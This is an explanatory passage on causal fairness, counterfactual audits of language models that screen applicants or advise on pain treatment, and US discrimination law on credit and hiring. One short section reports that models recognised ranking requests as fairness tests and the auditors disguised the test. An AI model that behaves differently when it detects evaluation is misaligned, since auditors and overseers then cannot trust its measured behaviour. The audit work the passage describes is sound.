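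The theorems have important exceptions. If changing race shifts everyone's test score by the same fixed amount, a college can satisfy the constraint by setting cut-offs that differ by that amount. Fair Add assumes exactly this kind of shift, so neither theorem applies to it. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare, since race probably affects test scores differently for different people. Some versions of path-specific fairness, including Nabi and Shpitser's, compare broader categories of applicants and so avoid the lottery, though the second theorem usually still applies. That theorem does not apply to a constraint on a single average across all applicants, or to populations in which many applicants have exactly the same value to the college. Counterfactual predictive parity, which concerns only rejected applicants, can be compatible with an efficient policy, but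 not in common cases, such as when the disadvantaged group has a lower average graduation rate.

The assumption about preferences is also disputable. Someone who thinks a college should not use race at all, or that it owes a place to people held back by bad schools, may reject the alternative policy in the table despite its better results. The efficient policies also generally set different cut-offs by race, which a college may not be free to do. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary equalised odds, which doesn't involve counterfactuals, so defenders of causal constraints can't easily dismiss the theorem as an objection to causality in particular or avoid it by switching to ordinary metrics.

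### Constraining a policy and auditing one

Measuring causal effects is still useful for learning how the college uses race. An auditor of the alternative policy would find that Black applicants with low scores have a 25 per cent chance of admission, while white applicants with the same scores have none. The theorem shows only that requiring such effects to be zero when designing the policy can make everyone worse off by their own standards.

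The same distinction applies to indirect effects. If an audit finds that unequal access to test coaching lowers disadvantaged applicants' scores by 4 points, the college could replace the test, offer coaching, or use each group's graduation record to interpret scores. A constraint on the decision rule prohibits the effect but does not help the college choose among these responses. Nilforoshan and colleagues propose that designers state how much they value diversity and choose the policy with the best expected consequences. Designers would still need causal estimates, in this case of how admission affects graduation, and people would have to agree on what they value.

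### The dispute over statistical parity

Naomi's fair score depends only on U, which has the same distribution among Black and white applicants. The two groups' average scores are therefore equal, as statistical parity (also called demographic parity) requires. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. They also report that two simple benchmark methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. In their view, designers should aim to preserve the order of individuals within each group.

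Ricardo Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He grants that the first claim holds in a special case, where the predictor uses only background causes that are independent of the attribute. The claim fails when the predictor uses a variable that is associated with race but not caused by it. With the age-based risk score in the New York section, for example, changing a defendant's race would not change his score, but the two groups' average scores differed. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) likewise says that counterfactual fairness does not necessarily produce fairness between groups.

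Naomi's two equations illustrate why the second claim fails. The school admitted half of each group under both, so it satisfied parity, but under the second equation every decision depended on race. Silva gives a similar example with normally distributed scores, in which the verdict depends on how strongly a person's results in the two worlds are correlated, and no data can reveal that correlation. He argues that Rosenblatt and Witter mistake a mathematical construction for the real background causes in their proof. Parity does imply counterfactual fairness when combined with some strong assumptions, such as that race has the same effect on everybody's score.

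Silva is right about the logic, but Rosenblatt and Witter have a practical point about models like those in the law school experiment, where race influences every recorded result. If the effect of race is a fixed shift, the fair score compares each applicant with others of the same race, which a school could do without a causal graph. The graph matters when the file includes variables that race does not influence, or when the school permits some causal paths from race.

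The Berkeley case shows how much it matters which variables a model is permitted to use. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies parity in the Berkeley graph. The university's 1973 admissions failed parity, so they also fail counterfactual fairness, even if every committee treated men and women alike. Kusner and colleagues suggest treating the choice of department as the applicant's own, and so allowing a model to use it.

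### Applicant profiles written by language models

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) apply these constraints to generated text in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*. In their example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment-support service. She gives a language model each person's sex and age and asks for a story that includes their education, employment and salary. She wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but she permits differences that arise through education.

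Their method makes these choices outside the language model:

1. It identifies the variables in the request and estimates how they are distributed in survey data.
2. It finds a causal graph in a library or asks a language model to propose one.
3. The analyst selects which effects to remove and which paths to permit.
4. The method adjusts the survey data in causal order, changing the inputs to each attribute but preserving each person's rank among similar people.
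5. It draws a record from the adjusted data, tells the language model to write a story with exactly those values, and checks the result.

Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models, using three American surveys and an artificial population. When they removed all three kinds of effect, the remaining gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed the path through education, a larger salary gap remained, as intended. The method also works when the analyst supplies a person's age, education, job and salary and asks for their sex. A version with all effects of sex removed then bases its answer on age alone.

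This use avoids two of the problems with admissions. Fictional applicants do not compete for places, so fairness to one takes nothing from another. The assumption that people keep their ranks is still the untestable kind Silva warns about, but no real person receives a wrong verdict if it is false. The new risk is that a service that works well for fictional women whose pay shows no direct effect of sex may work less well for real women whose pay does.

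The method also needs representative population data and a credible graph. If a language model proposes the graph, an expert may have to correct it. The method treats all the confounders as one block, so an analyst cannot remove the influence of region but keep that of age. It controls only the attributes that the analyst lists. Okanović and colleagues warn that a story with a fair salary can still contain stereotypes.

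## Language models that screen job applicants

Economists have long tested employers by sending out fictional job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting the replies. Auditors now run the same experiment on the language models that read applications for employers. In the audits described here, most recent models show no preference for white applicants' names, and some slightly favour Black applicants' names. Whether these results show that the models don't discriminate depends on what changing a name can measure.

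### Matched résumés sent to employers

The best-known experiment is by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each one a distinctively white name, such as Emily or Greg, or a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha or Jamal. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, employers who phoned reached a voicemail message recorded by someone of the matching race and sex. Applicants with white names needed about 10 résumés per callback and applicants with Black names about 15, so résumés with white names received about 50 per cent more callbacks. A stronger résumé also increased callbacks more for applicants with white names.

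Random assignment makes a causal graph unnecessary. Because chance decides the name, résumés with white and Black names are equally good on average, and no confounder can explain a difference in callbacks. If X is the name and D the callback, then:

Effect of the name = P(D given white name) − P(D given Black name)

The researchers don't need to know how employers decide, or which applicants would have done the job well.

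Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but this gap varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 individual companies as discriminating. Men and women received replies at about the same average rate, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, because some employers favored men and others favored women.

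### What a change of name measures

In *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu questions whether these experiments isolate the effect of race. Like the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose work she builds on, Hu regards race as a social category made up partly of unequal access to schools, jobs and health care. If they are right, it makes no sense to imagine a Black applicant becoming white while everything else about him stays the same. Hu adds that if race were only a surface trait, comparing the names Katie and Claire would be just as interesting as comparing Greg and Jamal. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because of what those names mean in American society.

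Jessica Hullman's *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) quotes a passage in which Hu asks who Jamal's white counterpart would be. Jamal has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, could have the same average at the same school, a 3.9 there after an adjustment for the gap between its Black and white pupils, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. A name swap always compares Jamal with a Greg who has an identical record, whereas counterfactual fairness, as in the law school case, would usually compare him with a Greg whose record had changed too.

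Defenders of the experiments reply, as mentioned in the first section, that changing the name changes what the employer perceives, not anyone's race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the reply leaves the problem unsolved, because if the experiment changes a perception, researchers still have to say what that perception contains. On a thin view, the employer perceives only skin colour or ancestry. They defend a thicker view, on which perceiving someone's race also brings in beliefs and expectations that affect how the employer reads the rest of the file.

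Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the files of two people under arrest, one Black and one white, neither with any earlier arrests. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may find the Black defendant's clean record more impressive. If the prosecutor then charges the white defendant more often, whether that is discrimination against white defendants depends on whether a prosecutor should make such an allowance, which the experiment can't determine.

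Names also carry information about class. Suppose an employer calls back 10 per cent of applicants whose names sound middle-class and 8 per cent of those whose names sound working-class, and pays no attention to race. If 80 per cent of the Black names in an experiment sound working-class, compared with 30 per cent of the white names, the experiment will find a gap of:

2 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 1 percentage point

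On the thin view, class is a confounder here, so the 1 point is not an effect of race, but on the thick view it may be part of that effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names in their study, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite other studies in which Black names prompted beliefs about class and criminal records.

Under either view, a name like Lakisha reduces callbacks by the same amount. The views differ on when to call that effect racial discrimination. In hiring, that question seems fairly easy to answer, because few people think an employer should be allowed to infer from an applicant's name that she is poor or has a criminal record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject the conclusions researchers have drawn from the résumé experiments, but they object that those conclusions rest on a moral premise as well as a sound method, and that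 researchers seldom state the premise.

### Scoring the same file twice

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so researchers compare averages across employers. They never learn whether a particular employer who ignored a résumé from "Jamal" would have phoned if the name had been "Greg". A language model normally keeps no memory of earlier requests, so an auditor can submit the same application under both names and see both decisions.

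This test needs far fewer assumptions and less data than most of the audits in the earlier cases. The auditor chooses the name, so the test doesn't require a causal graph. It also doesn't require a measure of accuracy or any record of how applicants performed, so missing outcomes and biased labels, such as the hospital's cost figures, can't distort the result. A language model reads the whole application, including the name, whereas COMPAS had no input for race.

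The result is correspondingly narrow, since it covers only the direct effect of the name on the model's output.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models from eight companies. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex, and differed only in their names, most of which came from the earlier experiments on employers. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

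Only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443:

Gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names had made no systematic difference, those 1,396 pairs would have split about 698 to 698, and chance would rarely have moved either count by more than about 40. The table shows seven of the 14 models. A negative gap means the model favoured Black names.

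| Model | Release | Applicants accepted | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
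| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them by a margin that is not significant after correction for the number of models tested, and four showed no significant gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

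Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. That is plausible, but the panel contains only one model from 2023, and the study did not vary how any model was trained. Models of similar age also differ widely. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B only four months before the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which showed no significant racial gap.

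GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is only loosely comparable with that of human employers. Gao and colleagues describe it as larger than the 1.6-point gap they attribute to Kline and colleagues, but the abstract of that experiment gives 2.1 points, which is about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also accepted 91 per cent of applicants, so a gap of 2 points means that it accepted roughly 92 per cent of those with white names and 90 per cent of those with Black names, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.98. In the 2004 experiment, the ratio was about two thirds.

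An average gap can also hide how much names matter to individual applicants. In 2,803 pairs, GPT-oss-120b accepted an applicant under one name and rejected the same applicant under the other, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. Because it accepted so few people, these reversals account for about 45 per cent of its acceptances. Its racial gap is close to zero because they nearly cancel out. Some may have nothing to do with race, since replacing Greg with Todd might change the answer just as often. Others may be random, because language models don't always repeat their answers exactly. Gao and colleagues report no test of either possibility, so their counts can't separate an effect of race on individual decisions from an effect of any change at all.

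### Five models and 36 comparisons

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the result of an audit depends on how the auditor poses the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

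They made 40,726 requests to five models. Anyone can download the weights of two of these, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The other three were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each of the three fields, they used 12 applicant profiles and 40 names, each signalling a sex and one of four races. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. The main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's, for each field and type of question. None of these 36 comparisons was significant after correction for their number. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black names did 0.2 points worse than white names, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better.

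The order of the list affected rankings about as much as race or sex did. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, and the difference between the two effects is within the margin of error. A seemingly neutral preference for applicants listed first could affect racial groups differently if an employer ordered the list in a way related to race, for example by putting applicants with referrals from current staff at the top. Position would then be a mediator between race and rank, and a test that shuffled the list would miss the effect.

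Another problem with side-by-side comparisons is that models can recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four copies of one application under names associated with four races, the models ranked them equal every time. When the models were shown the request again and asked what it was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. But they also gave equal ranks whenever the four copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties may have occurred just because the applications were otherwise identical.

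To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank applicants of different quality together and rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each level. Only 2 per cent of the time did the models identify the task as a fairness test unprompted. They never did so for applications submitted one at a time, which is mildly reassuring about audits like Gao and colleagues'. Multiple-choice questions gave much higher figures, even for lists with no racial contrast, so offering "a test of fairness" as an answer seems to make models more likely to choose it.

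An audit can easily lose the advantage of an experiment, as one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests shows. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names under one version of the wording. They then discovered that their schedule had given the Black names weaker applications. On applications that both groups shared, changing the wording shifted the gap by only 0.01 points.

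### Whether the two audits conflict

One audit found that half of the models it tested clearly favoured Black names, while the other found no significant difference anywhere. Differences in the audits' designs explain much of this disagreement.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, with a result for each | 5, mostly analysed together |
| Material for hiring | About 6,000 advertisements, four pairs of applicants each | 12 applicant profiles |
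| Yes-or-no decisions on Black and white names | 48,048 per model | 240 per model |
| Smallest gap the audit would usually detect | 0.3 to 0.7 points for one model | 0.5 points for the five models together |

The detection limits for Gao and colleagues follow from their published confidence intervals, with "usually" meaning four times in five.

Qwen3.5-397B is the only model in both audits. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. If the other four models in the second audit had no gap, a gap of that size in Qwen would raise the five-model average by only 0.2 points, which is too small for the audit to detect and lies at the edge of the reported interval.

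The results also depend on the applicants, because a name can change a yes-or-no decision only for someone close to the model's threshold. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, a gap of 0.2 points is about one of the 600 decisions on Black names, and the narrow interval implies that models gave nearly every profile the same answer whatever the name. Perhaps few of the 12 profiles were borderline. Gao and colleagues used thousands of advertisements, so they were more likely to include close cases.

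Ratings can show smaller differences than yes-or-no decisions, and the second audit's ratings point in the same direction as the first audit's results. On the five-point scale, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, but neither difference was significant after correction. Vohra and Ravikiran could also rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places in hiring rankings, but could rule out only larger penalties in lending and triage. Neither audit found a significant penalty for Black names in any model released after 2023. They differ on whether there is a small preference for Black names, and the second audit was not precise enough to exclude one in an individual model.

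### Noise and the choice of names

Hiring audits could adopt two checks from a November 2026 audit of medical advice. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked 17 models to rate patients' pain and decide whether to give opioids. Some models ran in more than one configuration, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations. Each case appeared with four races and two sexes, either stated in the file or signalled by the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

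One check is to measure how often a model changes its answer when the file stays the same. In an initial study of four models, Young and Matthews varied the seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. When they submitted the same file with a different seed, Ministral-3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 16 per cent of pairs. When they changed both the name and the seed, it changed its decision in 18.9 per cent. Most of those changes would have happened without the new name, but an auditor with only the 18.9 per cent figure might attribute them all to the patient's identity. With the seed fixed, changing the name altered 8.6 per cent of decisions.

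The other check is to use several names for each group. The model gemma3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names. Patients in the other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker on a scale of 0 to 10, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the audit, the effect of one name would have looked like an effect of race and sex.

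The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for treatment. In 237 of 238 comparisons on 50 clinician-written cases, Young and Matthews ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in the pain rating. The initial study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The larger study narrowed this range, but a difference of more than 10 points remained possible in nine of its 238 comparisons of opioid offers. Six differences were significant within a single configuration, and all favoured Black patients.

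The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the configuration. Swapping names can't detect this kind of fault, because a model that gives everyone the wrong dose treats all groups alike.

### Other signals of the same race

A model may also respond to race without responding to names. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled users' race in four ways: a first name, a direct statement, a conversation history, and a request written in African American English. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models, including GPT-5.2.

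The three models each gave three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice, at least two signals of race produced clear racial gaps in opposite directions. Tonneau and colleagues found that a test based on one signal gave the opposite direction to most signals in 32.4 per cent of cases. This measures disagreement rather than error, because the majority may be wrong. Names and conversation histories usually produced gaps near zero, while dialect and direct statements often produced larger ones.

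This is partly because models often don't connect the names with race. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3 per cent of users described as Black in the prompt, but for only 9 to 36 per cent of those with distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names. Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer for 5 to 11 per cent of users with such names. A model's stated guess may not reflect how it processes other requests. Still, these figures weaken the defence that a name swap changes what the decision-maker perceives, because distinctively Black names often didn't lead the models to answer "Black".

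Weak recognition can make a real effect look small. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 5 points if it takes them to be Black, and makes that inference from 20 per cent of Black names. A name swap will find a gap of:

0.20 × 5 = 1 percentage point

A real application may contain other clues, such as attendance at a historically Black college or membership in a Black professional society. If these make it almost certain that the applicant is Black, the penalty approaches 5 points, compared with the 1 point the audit reported.

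A model can also treat a group differently without inferring its race. OLMo2-7B never predicted that users writing in African American English were Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Translating a request into another dialect changes its grammar, vocabulary and apparent level of education, and the model may have been responding to any of these. For Black applicants who write in African American English, the result is an indirect effect, like that of Northern Bank's preference for unbroken employment histories in the first section. Whether this effect is acceptable depends on the job, because an employer hiring a copy editor has more reason to judge written style than one hiring a driver.

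Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals of race and reporting each result separately. The drawback is that realistic signals, such as dialect, change several things in the file at once. A direct statement of race changes almost nothing else, but few applicants write one.

### What stays fixed when only the name changes

Schools and employment gaps are on the résumé itself, so they stay the same in every pair. Suppose a model ignores names entirely but takes 10 points off an applicant's score for a career break, and 40 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have had one. Women's scores will be lower by:

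10 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 3 points

Changing the name on a résumé from Emily to Greg will not reveal a penalty for career breaks, because the career break stays on the résumé. The same problem arose at the hospital, where changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed their past bills. An auditor can delete the career break and measure how the score changes, but needs data on real applicants to know how many men and women have one. Deciding whether the penalty is justified also requires a judgement about the job.

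The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates whose profiles stated their race. For each job they wrote one advertisement that welcomed under-represented groups and another that used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The second version lowered non-white candidates' scores by a large margin, and advertisements full of words like "competitive" lowered women's scores. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the company, job title, location and date of each advertisement, so their audit could not have detected an effect of its wording.

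Employers also buy screening systems that do more than a language model alone. Such a system, like the Workday software now at issue in a federal lawsuit, may extract facts from a résumé, score them, rank the applicants and pass a shortlist to a recruiter. A tiny change in score can change who makes the shortlist. If the system shortlists ten people and the scores around tenth place differ by thousandths, a name that lowers an applicant's score by 0.002 may drop her from tenth to twelfth, even though the average change in score looks negligible.

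In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a whole ranking process of the kind staffing companies use. They wrote résumés for 100 fictional candidates and added signals of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence. For every signal, the changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the study's limits. But measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking, and of how well the ranking put qualified people first, produced some borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral résumés, which had no added signal, so at least some of the warnings had nothing to do with discrimination.

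A recruiter may correct the software's recommendations or simply accept them. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using simulated AI systems that preferred certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. An employer that relies on human review to catch a biased model would need to test the recruiters and the software together, by sending matched applications through the whole process.

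## Credit and hiring software under discrimination law

A rejected applicant in the United States can bring two main kinds of discrimination claim. She can claim disparate treatment if a lender or employer treated her worse because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact if a neutral practice harms her group more without sufficient justification. A causal audit suits a disparate treatment claim well. A disparate impact claim usually starts with a disparity metric, but she also needs a causal argument to win.

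### "Because of" a protected attribute

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids employers to reject someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court explained that this ordinarily means but-for causation. A court tests for it by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An auditor applies the same test to a model by changing an applicant's recorded sex and rerunning the model. An applicant can also win under Title VII if sex was only one motivating factor, although her remedies may then be more limited.

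Accuracy is no defence to a claim that an employer treated people differently because of their sex. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), an employer charged women almost 15 per cent more than men for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled against the employer, since many women would not live longer than the average man.

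Disparate treatment requires intent but not hostility. The Los Angeles department had an explicit rule that treated women differently, although it was not hostile to them. A bank that uses sex as an input to its credit score also treats people differently by an explicit rule, even if it has no hostile motive.

Neutral rules are harder to judge. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a woman challenged a Massachusetts law that put veterans ahead of everyone else for state jobs. Over 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, and the legislature knew the law would favour men. The Supreme Court upheld the law, finding that the legislature had passed it in spite of its effect on women, not because of it. Feeney was a constitutional case, but the same distinction has become important in credit.

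### Disparity, justification and alternatives

Disparate impact began with Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had never shown that they had anything to do with performance. Congress wrote a version of the Griggs test into Title VII in 1991:

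1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

If the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This helps an applicant evaluated by a neural network, because she may be unable to say which input hurt her.

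Predictive accuracy matters most at the second step. A lender can defend a credit score by showing that the score predicts default, and federal guidelines from 1978 let employers defend a test by showing that it predicts job performance. But the employer needs a sound measure of performance. In Albemarle Paper v. Moody (1975), a paper mill had checked its tests against supervisors' rankings of current employees. The Supreme Court found this inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used. A hiring model trained on managers' past decisions has the same weakness.

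At the third step, the applicant compares models. At the company with experience ratings, averaging over sex halved the hiring gap and barely reduced the model's agreement with past hiring decisions. Even if a court accepted those decisions as a measure of merit, the company would have difficulty showing that it needed the original model.

Age claims are easier for employers to defend against. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can rely on any reasonable factor other than age, and need not show that a less harmful alternative was unavailable.

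### The causal link in Inclusive Communities

In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), a non-profit group complained that Texas directed too many tax credits for low-income housing to Black neighbourhoods and too few to white suburbs. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate impact claims, but that a statistical disparity is not enough. The claimant must also identify a policy that causes the disparity, which the Court called a "robust causality requirement". The group lost when the case returned to the trial court, because it had objected to the department's discretion in general rather than to a specific policy.

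The cause in question is the practice rather than the protected attribute. Marta's bank, from the first section, approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and an unbroken employment history adds 50 percentage points to an applicant's chance of approval. If the bank instead added 25 points for everyone, total lending would stay the same, but it would approve 55 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. Using employment history therefore causes 10 points of the 20-point gap.

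The bank also adds 20 points for applicants over 40. Giving everyone 8 points instead would narrow the gap between men and women by 4 points. In the causal decomposition, those 4 points are a spurious effect, because being a man doesn't make an applicant older. But the age bonus does cause that part of the gap, so a disparate impact claim can cover an effect that an estimate of the causal effect of sex would leave out.

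Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a link of this kind is enough. In Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park (2018), a landlord in Virginia required every adult tenant to prove legal immigration status. A lower court had reasoned that the policy hurt Latino families only because more of them lacked that status, which the landlord had not caused. The appeals court rejected that reasoning and let the claim continue. A year later, another appeals court dismissed a claim against Texas landlords who refused housing vouchers, partly because nobody had alleged that their policy was why most local voucher holders were Black. On the second court's reasoning, a lender could answer almost any complaint about employment history by saying it did not cause the gaps in women's careers. Very few disparate impact claims could then succeed, because a neutral practice nearly always harms one group more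 through differences that already exist.

### The credit rule of 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" sex. Since 1976 it has also covered race, age and other traits. From 1977 the regulation under the Act included a statement that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is now responsible for the regulation, reversed this position in a final rule that was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

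Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A new official comment allows lenders to use neutral criteria unless they design or apply them as stand-ins for a protected attribute in order to help or harm people who have it.

That exception applies only if the criterion works as a proxy and somebody intended it to help or harm people because of the trait. In the hiring example with the sports club, a model trained without data on applicants' sex gave weight to club membership only because most members were men. If a lender's model did the same, membership would work as a proxy, but the training procedure would have found it without anyone intending to help or harm either sex, so the comment seems not to cover that case.

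The case is harder if an audit reveals the proxy and the lender keeps it, because the lender then applies the criterion knowing what it does. Under the reasoning in Feeney, knowledge alone isn't intent. But if membership predicts nothing about repayment once sex is in the model, the lender would struggle to offer an innocent reason for keeping the criterion.

The table compares what different findings can prove under the CFPB's reading of the Act and under laws that still allow disparate impact claims.

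| Finding about a credit model | Credit Act, as the CFPB reads it | Laws that allow disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| It approves fewer women than men | At most, circumstantial evidence of intent | The starting point, if a practice causes the gap |
| Changing an applicant's recorded sex changes the decision | Strong evidence of disparate treatment | Useful but not required |
| A neutral variable loses weight once sex enters the model | Evidence of a proxy, but not of intent | Weakens the lender's justification |
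| The score predicts default well | No defence for using sex, but may explain a neutral variable | Supports the lender's justification |
| An equally accurate model has a smaller gap | Possible evidence of intent, if the lender knew and refused it | Can win the case at the third step |

A causal audit therefore keeps more of its value under the new rule than a disparity metric does. But the audit that would provide the strongest evidence, which changes an applicant's recorded race or sex and checks whether the score changes, will usually find nothing because lenders rarely use either as an input. Evidence that a lender intentionally used a proxy is more likely to be in emails and design documents than in the model.

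Age is the only protected attribute that the rule allows as a variable in a credit scoring system. The system must be "demonstrably and statistically sound", and age must not count against elderly applicants. It is unclear whether the rule prevents a lender from training a model with sex as a variable and then averaging its predictions over sex, so that men and women with otherwise identical files get the same score.

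The CFPB left two other questions open. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so they estimate it from other data to check their own decisions. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could continue, but it declined to add guidance. Industry groups also wanted the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone can't establish disparate treatment. It replied that courts are best placed to decide.

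### The dispute over the rule

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit law, which has no phrase about the consequences of an action like the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable." The Supreme Court has looked for such language, and the old regulation relied entirely on congressional reports. The CFPB also argues that the effects test may push lenders to consider race, which raises constitutional concerns, and may deter them from trying new methods, including AI models that could expand credit.

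The rule drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report which said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also noted that punitive damages under the Act depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that conduct can be more or less intentional. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, describes the change as contrary to 50 years of consistent authority. This slightly overstates the case law, because by the CFPB's count two federal appeals courts had found that the Act allows disparate impact claims and two others had only assumed it.

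Inclusive Communities is the most awkward precedent for the CFPB. The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans closely resembles the credit law in wording and, like it, does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held that the section covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that the credit law has nothing similar. This is a reasonable distinction, but the Court explained its reading of the section so briefly that another court could easily conclude that the credit law covers disparate impact too.

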